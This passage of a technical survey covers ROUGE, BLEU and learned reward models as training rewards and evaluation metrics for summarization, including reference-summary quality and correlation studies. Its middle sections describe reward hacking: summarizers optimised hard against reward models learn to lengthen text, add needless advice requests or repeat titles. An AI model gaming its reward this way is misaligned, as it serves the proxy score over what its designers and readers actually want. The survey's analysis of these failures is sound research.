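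Both experiments were small, and the learned reward had an advantage because it was trained on ratings of CNN/DailyMail summaries. But the first experiment changed little except the reward, so it is good evidence that ROUGE was the worse reward for that system.

### Selecting the best of up to 2,048 summaries

Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with their reward models using best-of-N, a simpler method than reinforcement learning, which changes a model in ways that depend on many settings. For each Reddit post, they drew up to 2,048 summaries from the 1.3B supervised model and kept the one with the highest score, leaving the model unchanged. Only the order of the scores affects which summary is kept, so metrics with different scales can be compared fairly.

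A larger $N$ means stronger optimisation. To put a number on it, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the distribution of selected summaries differs from the model's original distribution. Let $u$ be the fraction of the model's summaries that score below a given one. If there are no ties, selection multiplies that summary's probability density by $N u^{N-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected summaries gives

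$$KL = \ln N + (N-1)\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \ln u \, du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

At $N = 2{,}048$ this is about 6.6 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Doubling $N$ adds at most 0.7 nats, so optimising hard with best-of-N requires many samples.

Labelers' preference rate for the selected summaries appeared to peak at a smaller $N$ with ROUGE than with any of the three reward models tested, and the peak was much lower. The data also suggested that quality fell much faster past the peak with ROUGE. ROUGE did worse even though it used the reference summary, which the reward models did not have. In ordinary use, a summarizer would have no reference to use for selection.

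ROUGE's weak agreement with labelers on ordinary samples explains part of this result. Suppose that, among a model's summaries of one post, a metric's scores and labelers' judgements follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. The agreement rate $a$ on random pairs and the expected gain from best-of-N are then

$$a = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi} \qquad \text{gain} = \rho\, E_N$$

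where $E_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution, and the gain is in standard deviations of labelers' judgements. The agreement rates for the 1.3B supervised model, 57.7% for ROUGE and 70.8% for the 6.7B reward model, imply correlations of about 0.24 and 0.61.

| $N$ | KL (nats) | Predicted gain, ROUGE | Predicted gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
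| 16 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 1.07 |
| 128 | 3.86 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| 2,048 | 6.63 | 0.82 | 2.09 |

The calculation predicts a much smaller improvement with ROUGE, as Stiennon and colleagues found. But it also predicts that quality keeps rising with $N$, so it cannot explain the peak. Unless the decline was due to chance, the relationship between ROUGE and quality must have weakened or reversed among the highest-scoring summaries. A correlation over ordinary samples would barely show this, because few of them score that high.

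In practice, only the reference itself gets a perfect score on every version of ROUGE. Fully optimising ROUGE would produce copies of the posters' own summaries, which labelers liked less than those of the 1.3B human-feedback model.

### Reward models also fail under strong optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues found the same kind of failure in their own reward model. They used reinforcement learning to train several summarizers against an earlier version of it, each with a different penalty for moving away from the supervised model. Labelers compared the results with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with stronger optimization they fell increasingly short of the quality the reward model predicted, until its scores and labelers' preferences moved in opposite directions.

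Some of these summarizers moved far from the supervised model. The researchers published samples from one with a KL divergence of 250, compared with 6.6 for best-of-2,048. The two figures are not directly comparable as measures of optimisation. When both methods reached the same average reward, their summaries were of similar quality, although reinforcement learning had moved the model further.

Tests with altered summaries exposed some specific weaknesses in the reward models:

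- When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7B reward model preferred the new version less than two thirds of the time. Other labelers preferred it about 76% of the time.
- Adding the sentence "What should I do?" to summaries of embarrassing stories, whose writers were not asking for advice, raised the 1.3B reward model's score in about two thirds of cases.
- When one candidate was the post's title and the other was the same title twice, the 6.7B model preferred the single title only 58% of the time.

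A summarizer trained heavily to score well on these reward models could learn to write longer summaries, ask for advice needlessly or repeat itself. But the reward models were good at detecting errors that ROUGE can easily miss. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the 6.7B reward model preferred the original about 97% of the time.

Summary quality eventually fell whether the summaries were optimised for the reward models or for ROUGE. With the reward models, quality peaked higher and after more optimisation.

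### Evidence that word overlap can work as a reward

The strongest evidence against a general pessimism about overlap scores comes from *BLEUBERI* (the name also refers to its training method). It tested BLEU, which combines n-gram precision with a penalty for short answers:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\right) \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

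Here $p_n$ is the n-gram precision, $w_n$ is a weight, and $c$ and $r$ are the lengths of the answer and the closest reference.

The researchers took 889 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a request to two language models and choose the better answer. The site has no reference answers, so the researchers had other language models write them. With five references, BLEU agreed with the users 74.2% of the time. Two strong reward models, with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters, agreed with them 76.7% and 77.6% of the time, although the paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger one. Always choosing the longer answer matched the users' choice 65.1% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

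BLEU needed good references to do this well. Agreement was still above 72% with a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, but it fell to 60.9%, lower than the length rule's, when the reference came from a model with 0.5 billion parameters. ROUGE-L performed about as well as BLEU with a single reference from Claude, so the result applies to ROUGE too.

The researchers then used BLEU as a training reward. They selected the 5,000 requests, out of 50,000, on which a model's initial answers scored lowest on BLEU. The model wrote eight answers to each request, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the eight. The table gives average results on four benchmarks of general instruction following, judged by GPT-4.1 mini. "Imitation" is supervised training on the reference answers for the same number of steps.

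| Starting model | Before training | Imitation | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 37.7 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 32.1 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

Using BLEU as the reward improved all three models and worked nearly as well as the reward model on two of them. Random rewards barely helped the 7B Qwen model and made the 3B one worse, so the BLEU scores were useful. Imitation did at least as well as BLEU on the Qwen models and about as well on Llama. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the reference answers, which both methods use.

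Two of the paper's authors also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the reward-trained model's in 67.5% of pairs, and the second did so in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second author strictly preferred the reward-trained model's answer in the other 47.5%. The result suggests similar quality, though 120 pairs are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The BLEU-trained model did better on two of three question sets in an automatic check of facts against web searches, with no clear difference on the third.

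The experiment produced nothing like the broken summaries of 2017. The researchers attributed this to stronger base models, better references and improved training algorithms. Their experiment differed from the summarization experiments in several ways that limit what its result shows about ROUGE.

Summarization made up about 2% of a larger sample of Chatbot Arena requests that the researchers sorted by type. Many of the other requests were for facts or a particular format, where a correct answer has to share certain words and numbers with the reference, whereas a good summary can select different facts from the reference. The two answers in each Chatbot Arena comparison usually came from different models, and the researchers removed ties, which left out many of the hardest choices.

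About half of the training references came from language models such as ChatGPT, and the rest from existing datasets of human-written answers. Most were probably better than what the models could write before this training, so a model that moved closer to them improved. On TL;DR, a model can write better summaries than the reference, so moving closer to the reference may make its summaries worse.

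Each model went through the 5,000 requests once. Unlike Stiennon and colleagues, the researchers did not measure quality at increasing levels of optimisation. With more training on BLEU, quality might have peaked and then fallen.

A further experiment shows that a score can agree with users on ordinary answers without being a good reward. With a single reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro, BLEU agreed with users 69.5% of the time, well above chance. But when the researchers trained the 7B model on Gemini's references, its benchmark average was 34.6, almost the same as before training. With Claude's references, it was 42.4. Gemini's answers to the Chatbot Arena requests were about 4.5 times as long as the answers BLEU scored, which may partly explain the poor result. Across the five models that supplied references for training, the correlation between agreement with users and training results was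 0.34, too weak to mean much with five data points.

Later papers have been less favourable to BLEU. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports that a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with a strong reward model scored roughly 13 points higher on tests of chat and creative writing than one trained with BLEU as the reward. That model had also learned to reason before answering, so the reward may not account for the whole gap. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) argues that n-gram precision misses key content and gives a noisy training signal.

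### Rewards in recent summarization research

Researchers still train summarizers on ROUGE. *LexLattice* (2026) describes a multilingual system that selects whole paragraphs from a document. After supervised training, the system is trained further with the average of three ROUGE F1 scores as its reward. The paper presents this as directly optimising the quality of the extract, which assumes that ROUGE and quality are the same thing. But the design does rule out some of the failures of 2017, because the system cannot write fragments of its own and a fixed word limit stops it from gaining recall by selecting more text.

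*Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) uses ROUGE to evaluate a model but not to train it. It rewards the model for outputs that agree with its other outputs for the same source. On XSum, a set of news articles with very short summaries, this raised a Llama model's ROUGE-L score from 0.361 to 0.419. Because the reward needs no reference summary, this gain is stronger evidence of improvement than it would be for a model trained on ROUGE, but it does not show that readers preferred the new summaries.

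Some researchers train summarizers on measures other than overlap. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) combines a reward for covering the right topics with one for length. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) trains on scores from FineSurE, an automatic evaluator, and warns that a summarizer may overfit to those scores at the expense of qualities they don't measure, such as fluency. A more sophisticated score does not remove the problem that Paulus and colleagues found.

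Gehrmann argues that evaluation metrics and reward models do the same job, since both score texts and should match human judgement. He found that researchers in the two fields rarely cite each other, and tested whether either field could learn from the other. His results show that a specialised metric can still beat a much larger general model at a narrow task. On difficult pairs of English-to-Chinese translations, a small translation metric from 2022 picked the better one 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. On 7,793 summaries, a metric trained to judge whether the source supported a summary had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, while large language models given the same task reached between 0.42 and 0.50.

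He thinks metrics that compare meaning rather than words have greatly reduced reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what its designers intended. But he thinks an unhackable reward is probably impossible and, citing Goodhart's law, advises against using one measure as both the reward and the test. The 2017 experiment illustrates the danger, because the model that wrote in fragments was the best of the three on two of the three ROUGE scores, but human readers judged it the worst.

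## How good the reference summaries are

A model that learns to write more like the references gets higher ROUGE scores, but its summaries usually improve only while the references are better than the summaries it already writes.

In the Reddit and news datasets behind much of the research on ROUGE, people often rate good machine summaries above the references. A 2026 study of mostly longer and more varied sources found the opposite. The difference seems to depend on who wrote the references and why, and on how researchers asked people to judge them.

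### Where the references come from

Most of these reference summaries were originally written for another purpose. Stiennon and colleagues point out that people reading the bullet-point highlights in CNN/DailyMail had often already seen the headline, which the dataset leaves out. The highlights can therefore omit the main point of the story.

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, give the example of an article about a pink Hermes handbag on sale for £140,000. The reference calls it a "rare tote" and omits the price. It names Hermes only in its last sentence, without explaining that the company makes the bag. Including the price would not raise a summary's ROUGE score.

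In XSum, a dataset of BBC articles, each reference summary is the article's opening sentence, which is removed from the source text. If a fact appeared only in that sentence, it is in the reference but not in the source, and a model can match it only by guessing.

One man wrote on Reddit that he was about to go on his first ever date, although he once had a girlfriend for three years. His own summary, which serves as the reference, begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which suggests he was returning to dating. The 6.7B human-feedback model's summary correctly calls it his first ever date, while the 6.7B supervised model's summary doesn't mention that it is a first date. Both models' summaries share 11 words with the reference, but the human-feedback summary is slightly longer, so its ROUGE-1 F1 is lower, about 0.45 compared with 0.48.

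### Ratings of the Reddit and CNN/DailyMail references

On TL;DR, labelers preferred the 6.7B human-feedback model's summaries to the references about 70% of the time. Its summaries were longer, so Stiennon and colleagues estimated what the preference would be at equal length. They fitted a logistic regression to the human comparisons, which can be written as

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(s_A - s_B + b \log \frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\right)$$

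where $s$ is a fitted strength for each source of summaries, $\ell$ is a summary's length, and $b$ is the effect of length. Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term. The preference for the model fell to about 65%, which is still substantial given that two labelers agreed with each other on only about 73% of these comparisons.

The ratings out of 7 gave a similar result. Labelers gave the top overall score to 23% of the references, 20% of the supervised model's summaries, and 45% of the human-feedback model's. ROUGE's agreement with labelers fell to chance only for the human-feedback model. This fits the idea that ROUGE stops working when a model writes better summaries than the references, though it is a single case.

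On CNN/DailyMail, the references scored lower than the first three sentences of the article.

| Summary | Average length (characters) | Overall rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B supervised model | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5 | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences | 475 | 6.23 |

The three sentences were about 50% longer than the references and so could cover more. Among these three-sentence summaries, each extra 100 characters went with a rating 0.34 points higher. At the references' average length, their predicted rating is

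$$6.23 - 0.34 \times \frac{475 - 314}{100} \approx 5.68$$

which is only 0.14 points above the references. The adjustment can also run the other way. Longer references gained only 0.14 points per 100 characters, so references as long as the three sentences would have a predicted rating of about 5.77, still 0.46 points below 6.23. The size of the lead therefore depends on the direction of the adjustment.

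The comparison with T5 needs no adjustment for length, because its summaries were almost exactly as long as the references. Labelers rated T5's summaries 0.38 points higher than the references it was trained on, so even a supervised model can write better news summaries than the ones in its training data.

The references' low ratings surprised Stiennon and colleagues, who checked a sample of 143 comparisons themselves. Labelers had rated the article's first three sentences at least 3 points above the reference in 20 of them, and the reference at least 3 points higher in only seven. Of the 20 references, 13 omitted a key point and 10 added information that was not in the article, so at least three did both. Leaving out these 20 cases would have raised the references' relative score by about 0.5 points.

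The researchers judged the labelers' decisions reasonable. They had told labelers to put less weight on how smoothly the sentences flowed, because the references had started as bullet points. Without that instruction, the references might have scored even lower.

### GPT-3 against models trained on the references

Large language models made the problem more visible because they could summarize news without training on these datasets. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared three systems. BRIO was a leading supervised model, with one version for each dataset. T0 was trained on many tasks, including summarization on standard datasets. The third, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, received only the article and a request to summarize it in a given number of sentences.

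Goyal and colleagues collected 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from 2022, so that GPT-3 was unlikely to have seen them in training. For each article, three crowd workers chose the best and worst summaries. The workers received no definition of quality and judged by what they would like to see while browsing the web. The researchers measured ROUGE separately, on 500 articles from each of the standard test sets.

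| System | ROUGE-L, CNN | Chosen as best, CNN | ROUGE-L, XSum | Chosen as best, BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 31.4 | 36% | 41.0 | 20% |
| T0 | 28.5 | 8% | 35.8 | 30% |
| GPT-3 | 24.7 | 58% | 20.6 | 57% |

For the BBC, ROUGE-L and the crowd workers ranked the three systems in opposite orders. For CNN, the two rankings matched only in placing BRIO above T0. The ROUGE-L gaps between BRIO and GPT-3, 6.7 and 20.4 points, are far larger than the half-point gains that make close comparisons unreliable. So even a large gap in ROUGE can be unreliable when only one of the systems has learned from the references.

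Results on Newsroom, a fourth news dataset, support this explanation. T0 was trained on the other three datasets and scored higher than GPT-3 on all of them. It was not trained on Newsroom, where its ROUGE-L score was 21.4, slightly below GPT-3's 22.2.

The crowd workers in the preference study did not judge any references, so the study shows only that they disliked the summaries of models that imitate references. GPT-3's summaries of CNN articles were also longer, at about 68 words compared with 58 for BRIO and 40 for T0. Hu and colleagues found that people tend to favour longer news summaries, so length may explain part of GPT-3's lead. The workers' preferences also differed, and the three unanimously chose GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles.

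Automatic scores also failed here for reasons other than poor references. Goyal and colleagues tested metrics that use the article instead of a reference summary, and none of them reproduced the human ranking on both CNN and XSum. Some of these metrics were trained on reference summaries as examples of good summaries, and researchers had developed others by testing them on supervised models.

### Better references for the same articles

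Zhang and colleagues had crowd workers rate the reference summaries and model summaries of 100 articles each from CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The workers marked whether each summary was faithful to the article and rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. The faithfulness score is the share of "yes" answers. Pegasus is a supervised model, and Instruct Davinci is a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The last row shows Instruct Davinci's results when the prompt included five articles with their references as examples.

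| Summaries | CNN/DailyMail: faithful | Coherence | Relevance | XSum: faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| Pegasus | 0.97 | 3.93 | 4.38 | 0.57 | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| Instruct Davinci | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 | 0.97 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Instruct Davinci with examples | 0.98 | 4.13 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 4.83 | 4.33 |

Only 37% of the XSum references were faithful to the article. Showing Instruct Davinci five of them moved its own summaries closer to the references. The summaries became more coherent, but the share that were faithful fell from 97% to 77%.

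ROUGE-L followed the same pattern. On XSum, where the references were fairly coherent, its system-level Kendall's tau was 0.71 with coherence but −0.27 with faithfulness. On CNN/DailyMail, tau was 0.72 with relevance, even though most systems had higher relevance ratings than the references. A reference can therefore help rank systems even if it is not the best summary. But the comparison included some very poor systems, two with relevance ratings below 2, which makes a high correlation easier to get. ROUGE-L also still scored the supervised models above the large language models. When Zhang and colleagues compared only the large language models, a model that scored more than 5 points above another usually had better human ratings.

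They then hired six freelance writers to summarize 50 articles from each dataset. Three writers summarized each article in about 50 words, as if for a newsletter. Crowd workers rated a random sample of 100 of the new summaries. The figures below combine the two datasets.

| Summaries | Faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original references | 0.64 | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
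| Instruct Davinci | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |

With the freelance summaries as references, the correlation between ROUGE-L and faithfulness on XSum changed from negative to clearly positive. The researchers plot this change but don't report the new coefficient. Faithfulness on XSum also had the most room for improvement, since the original references were least reliable there, and having three new summaries per article may have helped too. The result is good evidence that bad references can make ROUGE misleading, but it doesn't show how much ROUGE would benefit from better references elsewhere.

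*Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) reports that metrics' rankings of systems were closer to human raters' rankings when the metrics used references written by large language models instead of the original references.

Even with good references, ROUGE still depends on wording. Six raters compared 100 pairs of summaries matched for length, and overall they were evenly split between the freelance writers and Instruct Davinci. But the passages that Instruct Davinci copied from the article averaged 12.1 words, compared with 2.1 for the writers. Two equally good summaries could therefore share few phrases, and ROUGE would give the model a low score for a difference in style.

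The raters also disagreed about which style was better. Each rater had a consistent preference, but their agreement coefficient for overall preference was 0.07, where 0 is the level expected by chance. One rater, who had also written summaries for the project, paraphrased heavily when writing but preferred Instruct Davinci's summaries 57% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues called the original references "extremely low quality" when they first released the study in 2023. They were more careful in the published version, where they accepted that highlights may work well on a news site and argued only that highlights are unsuitable for judging summaries in general.

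### Evidence that human summaries are still ahead

For *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) built new test sets of 50 items for each of five tasks, including news, dialogue and computer code. Two raters per task compared summaries in pairs and consistently preferred those by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the human references. Annotators also found 151 sentences with unsupported or incorrect content in the references, compared with 43 in GPT-4's summaries. Pu and colleagues concluded that most conventional summarization research was no longer necessary and that researchers should abandon ROUGE.

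In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the references. They compared human references with summaries from five models available in spring 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The sources were Chinese novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles, recorded research talks and European Union laws in 24 languages. For each of 1,820 items, three crowd workers rated all six summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities and then ranked them overall, without knowing that a human had written one of them.

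The human reference ranked above each model's summary 66% to 90% of the time. It scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the reference on coherence. Most differences in conciseness were not statistically significant.

The models might have seen the published references in training, so Liu and colleagues also commissioned 120 new human summaries. With these, the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew on all five datasets. For scientific papers, the lead in informativeness rose from 0.34 to 0.43 points.

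### Why the studies disagree

Better models cannot explain the reversal, because the 2026 study used much newer models than GPT-3 and GPT-4. A preference for longer summaries is also an unlikely cause, because the human references in that study were shorter than the models' summaries.

The references are a more likely explanation. Pu and colleagues built several of their test sets the same way as the older ones, including a news set modelled on CNN/DailyMail. Many references in the 2026 study came from people whose task was to condense the source, such as editors who wrote synopses of novels and officials who summarized laws. Liu and colleagues also gave their writers up to two hours for each new summary, whereas the freelancers in the earlier news study needed about 12 to 15 minutes per article.

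The length of the sources probably matters too. Liu and colleagues divided the scientific papers into three groups by length and had language models score the summaries. The human summaries scored higher on informativeness than the model summaries, by 0.18 points for the shortest papers and 0.54 for the longest. A news article may be too short for a careful writer to do much better than a good model.

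Liu and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to rating methods. They argue that a single overall choice lets fluent writing hide missing content, whereas separate ratings expose it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because their raters also ranked the human references first overall. But those raters had also scored each summary for informativeness and faithfulness, which may have led them to give content more weight.

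The raters were also chosen more selectively. Only 167 of 787 candidates passed a test that required their ratings to match an expert's, and the researchers later excluded those whose ratings drifted too far from the other raters'. Goyal and colleagues, by contrast, wanted the untrained preferences of people browsing the news. A metric that matches one group's preferences may not match the other's.

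Part of the difference also comes from how the studies checked facts. Pu and colleagues counted any statement the source didn't support as an error. Such unsupported additions made up 73% of the references' errors in multi-document news and 89% in code, the two tasks where the references did worst. Liu and colleagues argue that human writers often add true background, so the team also checked claims against the web. With the web check, the human references were more accurate than the models' summaries. When the team checked against the source alone, the references were less accurate than the models' summaries on the scientific papers, where writers often explain technical ideas to general readers, but were still more accurate on the other four datasets.

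Readers care whether a fact added to the reference summary is true, but it makes little difference to ROUGE, because a summary that keeps strictly to the source will usually miss the fact and lose recall either way.

Where human references are more informative than a model's summaries, making the summaries more like the references could still improve their content, so ROUGE might remain useful. Liu and colleagues did not compare ROUGE scores with their ratings to test this. For the Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect a large set of high-quality human summaries, so it is unknown whether better references would have raised ROUGE's agreement with labelers above 50%.

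## How well ROUGE matches human ratings of language-model summaries

Most of the correlation studies covered systems built before 2020. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested ROUGE against human judgements of summaries by large language models, and most found weak agreement. Their figures do not all measure the same thing. Some studies used ROUGE to compare each summary with the source text or a list of titles instead of a reference summary. In one study, people reported factual errors rather than rating quality.

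### Four language models on 12 kinds of text

*References Matter* comes closest to directly comparing older and newer systems. It tested the same metrics on SummEval, which has news summaries by 16 systems from 2017 to 2019, and GUMSum, which has 48 English documents in 12 genres, each with five human summaries. Four language models summarized the GUMSum documents, and three master's students in computational linguistics rated the results for the four qualities used in SummEval.

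For single summaries, the correlation between ROUGE and human ratings was weak on SummEval and weaker on GUMSum. Adding references steadily raised the correlation on SummEval, but made no difference or slightly lowered it on GUMSum. Only the SummEval results, which come from older systems, therefore support the researchers' general advice to use more references.

They attribute the lower correlations on GUMSum to the higher quality of the summaries, but the two datasets differ in many other ways. GUMSum covers many genres and limits each summary to one sentence of at most 380 characters. SummEval's raters were experts who revised their scores after seeing each other's. SummEval also has four times as many systems, some much better than others, while the four language models tested on GUMSum received similar ratings. The table gives these four models' ROUGE-1 scores, using the best match among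 the five references, and their average ratings out of 5.

| Model | ROUGE-1 | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 4.42 | 4.61 | 4.74 | 4.07 |
| Claude 3.5 | 45.0 | 4.75 | 4.48 | 4.82 | 4.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 44.0 | 4.66 | 4.33 | 4.68 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3 (3B) | 43.5 | 4.71 | 4.14 | 4.78 | 4.09 |

ROUGE-1 ranks the four models in the same order as the consistency ratings, but this may be chance. A random ordering of four models would match a given order one time in 24, and with four independent qualities the chance of at least one match would be about one in six. For relevance, GPT-4o had the highest ROUGE-1 score and the lowest rating, and ROUGE-1 agreed with the raters on only three of the six pairs of models. The researchers did not calculate system-level correlations for GUMSum because it has so few systems.

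The four models also summarized the SummEval articles, but nobody rated those summaries. Such ratings would have shown whether the correlation falls when only the systems change.

### Rankings that depend on the reference

The same researchers measured how much a ranking of systems depends on who wrote the references. They picked one human summary at random for each document, ranked the systems by their scores against those references, and repeated this 100 times. They then calculated Kendall's tau between the rankings. Besides SummEval and GUMSum, they used 489 news documents from DUC 2004, whose references are at most 75 characters long. The table gives the average tau. BLEURT is a neural metric trained on human ratings.

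| Metric | SummEval, 16 older systems | SummEval, 4 language models | GUMSum, 4 language models | DUC 2004, 4 language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| BERTScore | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

A tau of 0.48 means two sets of references put about 74% of system pairs in the same order. On GUMSum, some pairs of ROUGE-2 rankings were exact opposites. A researcher with one reference per document could therefore choose a different model as best if other people had written the references.

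The first two columns use the same articles and references. In those columns, ROUGE ranked the language models at least as consistently as it ranked the older systems, so the switch to language models did not by itself make the rankings less stable.

The researchers suspect that the very short summaries explain the high stability on DUC 2004. Larger gaps between the models probably helped too, since their ROUGE-1 scores spanned about 10 points on DUC 2004 and only 3.5 on GUMSum. The DUC 2004 scores are also averaged over 489 documents, compared with 48 for GUMSum, and an average over more documents varies less.

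Extra references made the rankings more stable. When each summary was scored against its best-matching reference, ROUGE needed five to ten references on SummEval to become as stable as BERTScore was with one. Averaging the scores across references worked better than taking the best match. However, a stable metric can still produce the same wrong ranking with every set of references.

One result from this study favours ROUGE. SummEval has ten crowd-written summaries of each article as well as the original CNN/DailyMail highlights. When the researchers compared the highlights with those ten summaries, the highlights almost always got lower ROUGE and BLEU scores than every model's summaries. People in several earlier studies had also rated the highlights below good machine summaries. With better references, ROUGE therefore reflected a difference that it cannot reflect when the highlights are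 the references. The highlights' bullet-point style may also have lowered their scores.

### Summaries in eight languages

Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond N-Grams*, tested ROUGE on news summaries that GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote in eight languages. They aimed to have three people rate each summary from 1 to 4 for coherence and for completeness (how well it captures the main ideas).

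In an earlier round, the ratings had been too similar to analyse, so the researchers damaged a third of the summaries, for example by swapping names, inserting an unrelated sentence or reordering sentences. This should have made the good and bad summaries easier to tell apart, but the correlations were still low. The table gives Pearson correlations with completeness. COMET is a neural metric trained to predict human ratings of translations, and the Gemini judge is Gemini 1.0 Pro given the raters' instructions.

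| Languages | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-1 on word pieces | Gemini judge | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Yoruba | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Japanese, Turkish | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Spanish, Ukrainian | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Arabic, Hebrew | −0.20 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

Mondshine and colleagues attribute the negative correlation for Arabic and Hebrew to grammar. Both languages combine several units of meaning in one written word, so two texts can use the same vocabulary but share few exact words. Splitting words into pieces before counting matches made the correlation positive, which supports this explanation.

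Pooling the two languages may also have distorted the result. The average completeness rating was 3.5 for Hebrew and 2.7 for Arabic. If ROUGE scores were higher in Arabic, the combined correlation could be negative even if the correlation within each language was positive.

*Re-Evaluating Evaluation for Multilingual Summarization* (Forde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported in a small pilot study that standard metrics were unreliable in English and even less reliable in Chinese and Indonesian. Evidence that a metric works in English is therefore a poor guide to how well it works in other languages.

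### Patents and fixed terminology

Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-ReSum*, compared 14 automatic metrics with human ratings on seven datasets of news, Reddit posts, scientific papers, government reports and patents. They concluded that word-overlap metrics correlated weakly or negatively with human judgement in most settings. But the clearly negative correlations were for BLEU, which had a Kendall's tau of −0.61 with accuracy on scientific papers. On the non-patent datasets, tau for the three ROUGE scores ranged from −0.08 to 0.55.

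The figures for Reddit posts and two of the news sets must be based on individual summaries, while the others appear to be based on system averages. Each of those two news sets contains only one model, and a tau of 0.08 could not be highly significant with only the eight models in the Reddit data.

For the new patent data, six models each summarized 30 patents on communication and streaming technology, and three master's students in computing and engineering rated the 180 summaries from 1 to 5. ROUGE-1 had a tau of 0.80 with the ratings for accuracy, 0.74 with those for coverage and 0.60 with those for clarity, the highest figures for any ROUGE score in the study.

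Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the fixed terminology of patents. A paraphrase in a news summary can lose ROUGE points without misleading the reader, but a different term in a patent can change what the invention legally covers, so an accurate summary has to keep the original one. As a result, fewer good patent summaries lose points for paraphrasing, and a missing term is more likely to be a real mistake. For example, the model LongT5 changed "RIBS", which a patent had defined as "Radio Interface Based Synchronization", to "bribs coordination", an error that would lower both the ROUGE score and a careful reader's rating.

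The explanation is plausible, but the data give it little support. Without ties, a tau of 0.80 is possible for five systems but not for six, so the calculation apparently left one model out. With five systems, 0.80 means ROUGE-1 and the raters agreed on the order of nine of the ten pairs. A random order would give a tau at least as far from zero about 8% of the time, and the result was not statistically significant.

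BLEU's correlations were −0.80, −0.74 and −0.60, the same size as ROUGE-1's but negative, even though BLEU also counts shared words and so should also have benefited from fixed terminology. The researchers also noted that three models copied long passages and so received high ROUGE scores but low ratings for clarity, which is hard to reconcile with a positive correlation between ROUGE-1 and clarity.

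Nguyen and colleagues set out to evaluate summaries without references and describe none for the patents, so ROUGE probably measured each summary's overlap with the patent text, not a reference summary. If so, summaries that copied from the patent would have scored higher.

Their study also includes few summaries by large language models. GPT-3.5 was the only recent model among the six patent summarizers, and most of the other datasets contain summaries by older supervised models. The results are better evidence of how ROUGE's performance varies between kinds of document than of how well it works on summaries by current models.

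### Readers with their own questions

In most studies, raters judge summaries of texts they had no reason to read. In *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people, including researchers, nurses and students, who asked questions that arose in their own work. For each question, a system found ten relevant paper abstracts, and Llama 3.3 (70B) and DeepSeek-V3.1 each wrote two summaries of them, one tailored to the reader's job and expertise.

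The reader compared the four summaries in a knockout tournament, choosing one from each of two pairs and then one of the two winners. The reader could also answer "neither". The 140 questions produced 420 comparisons.

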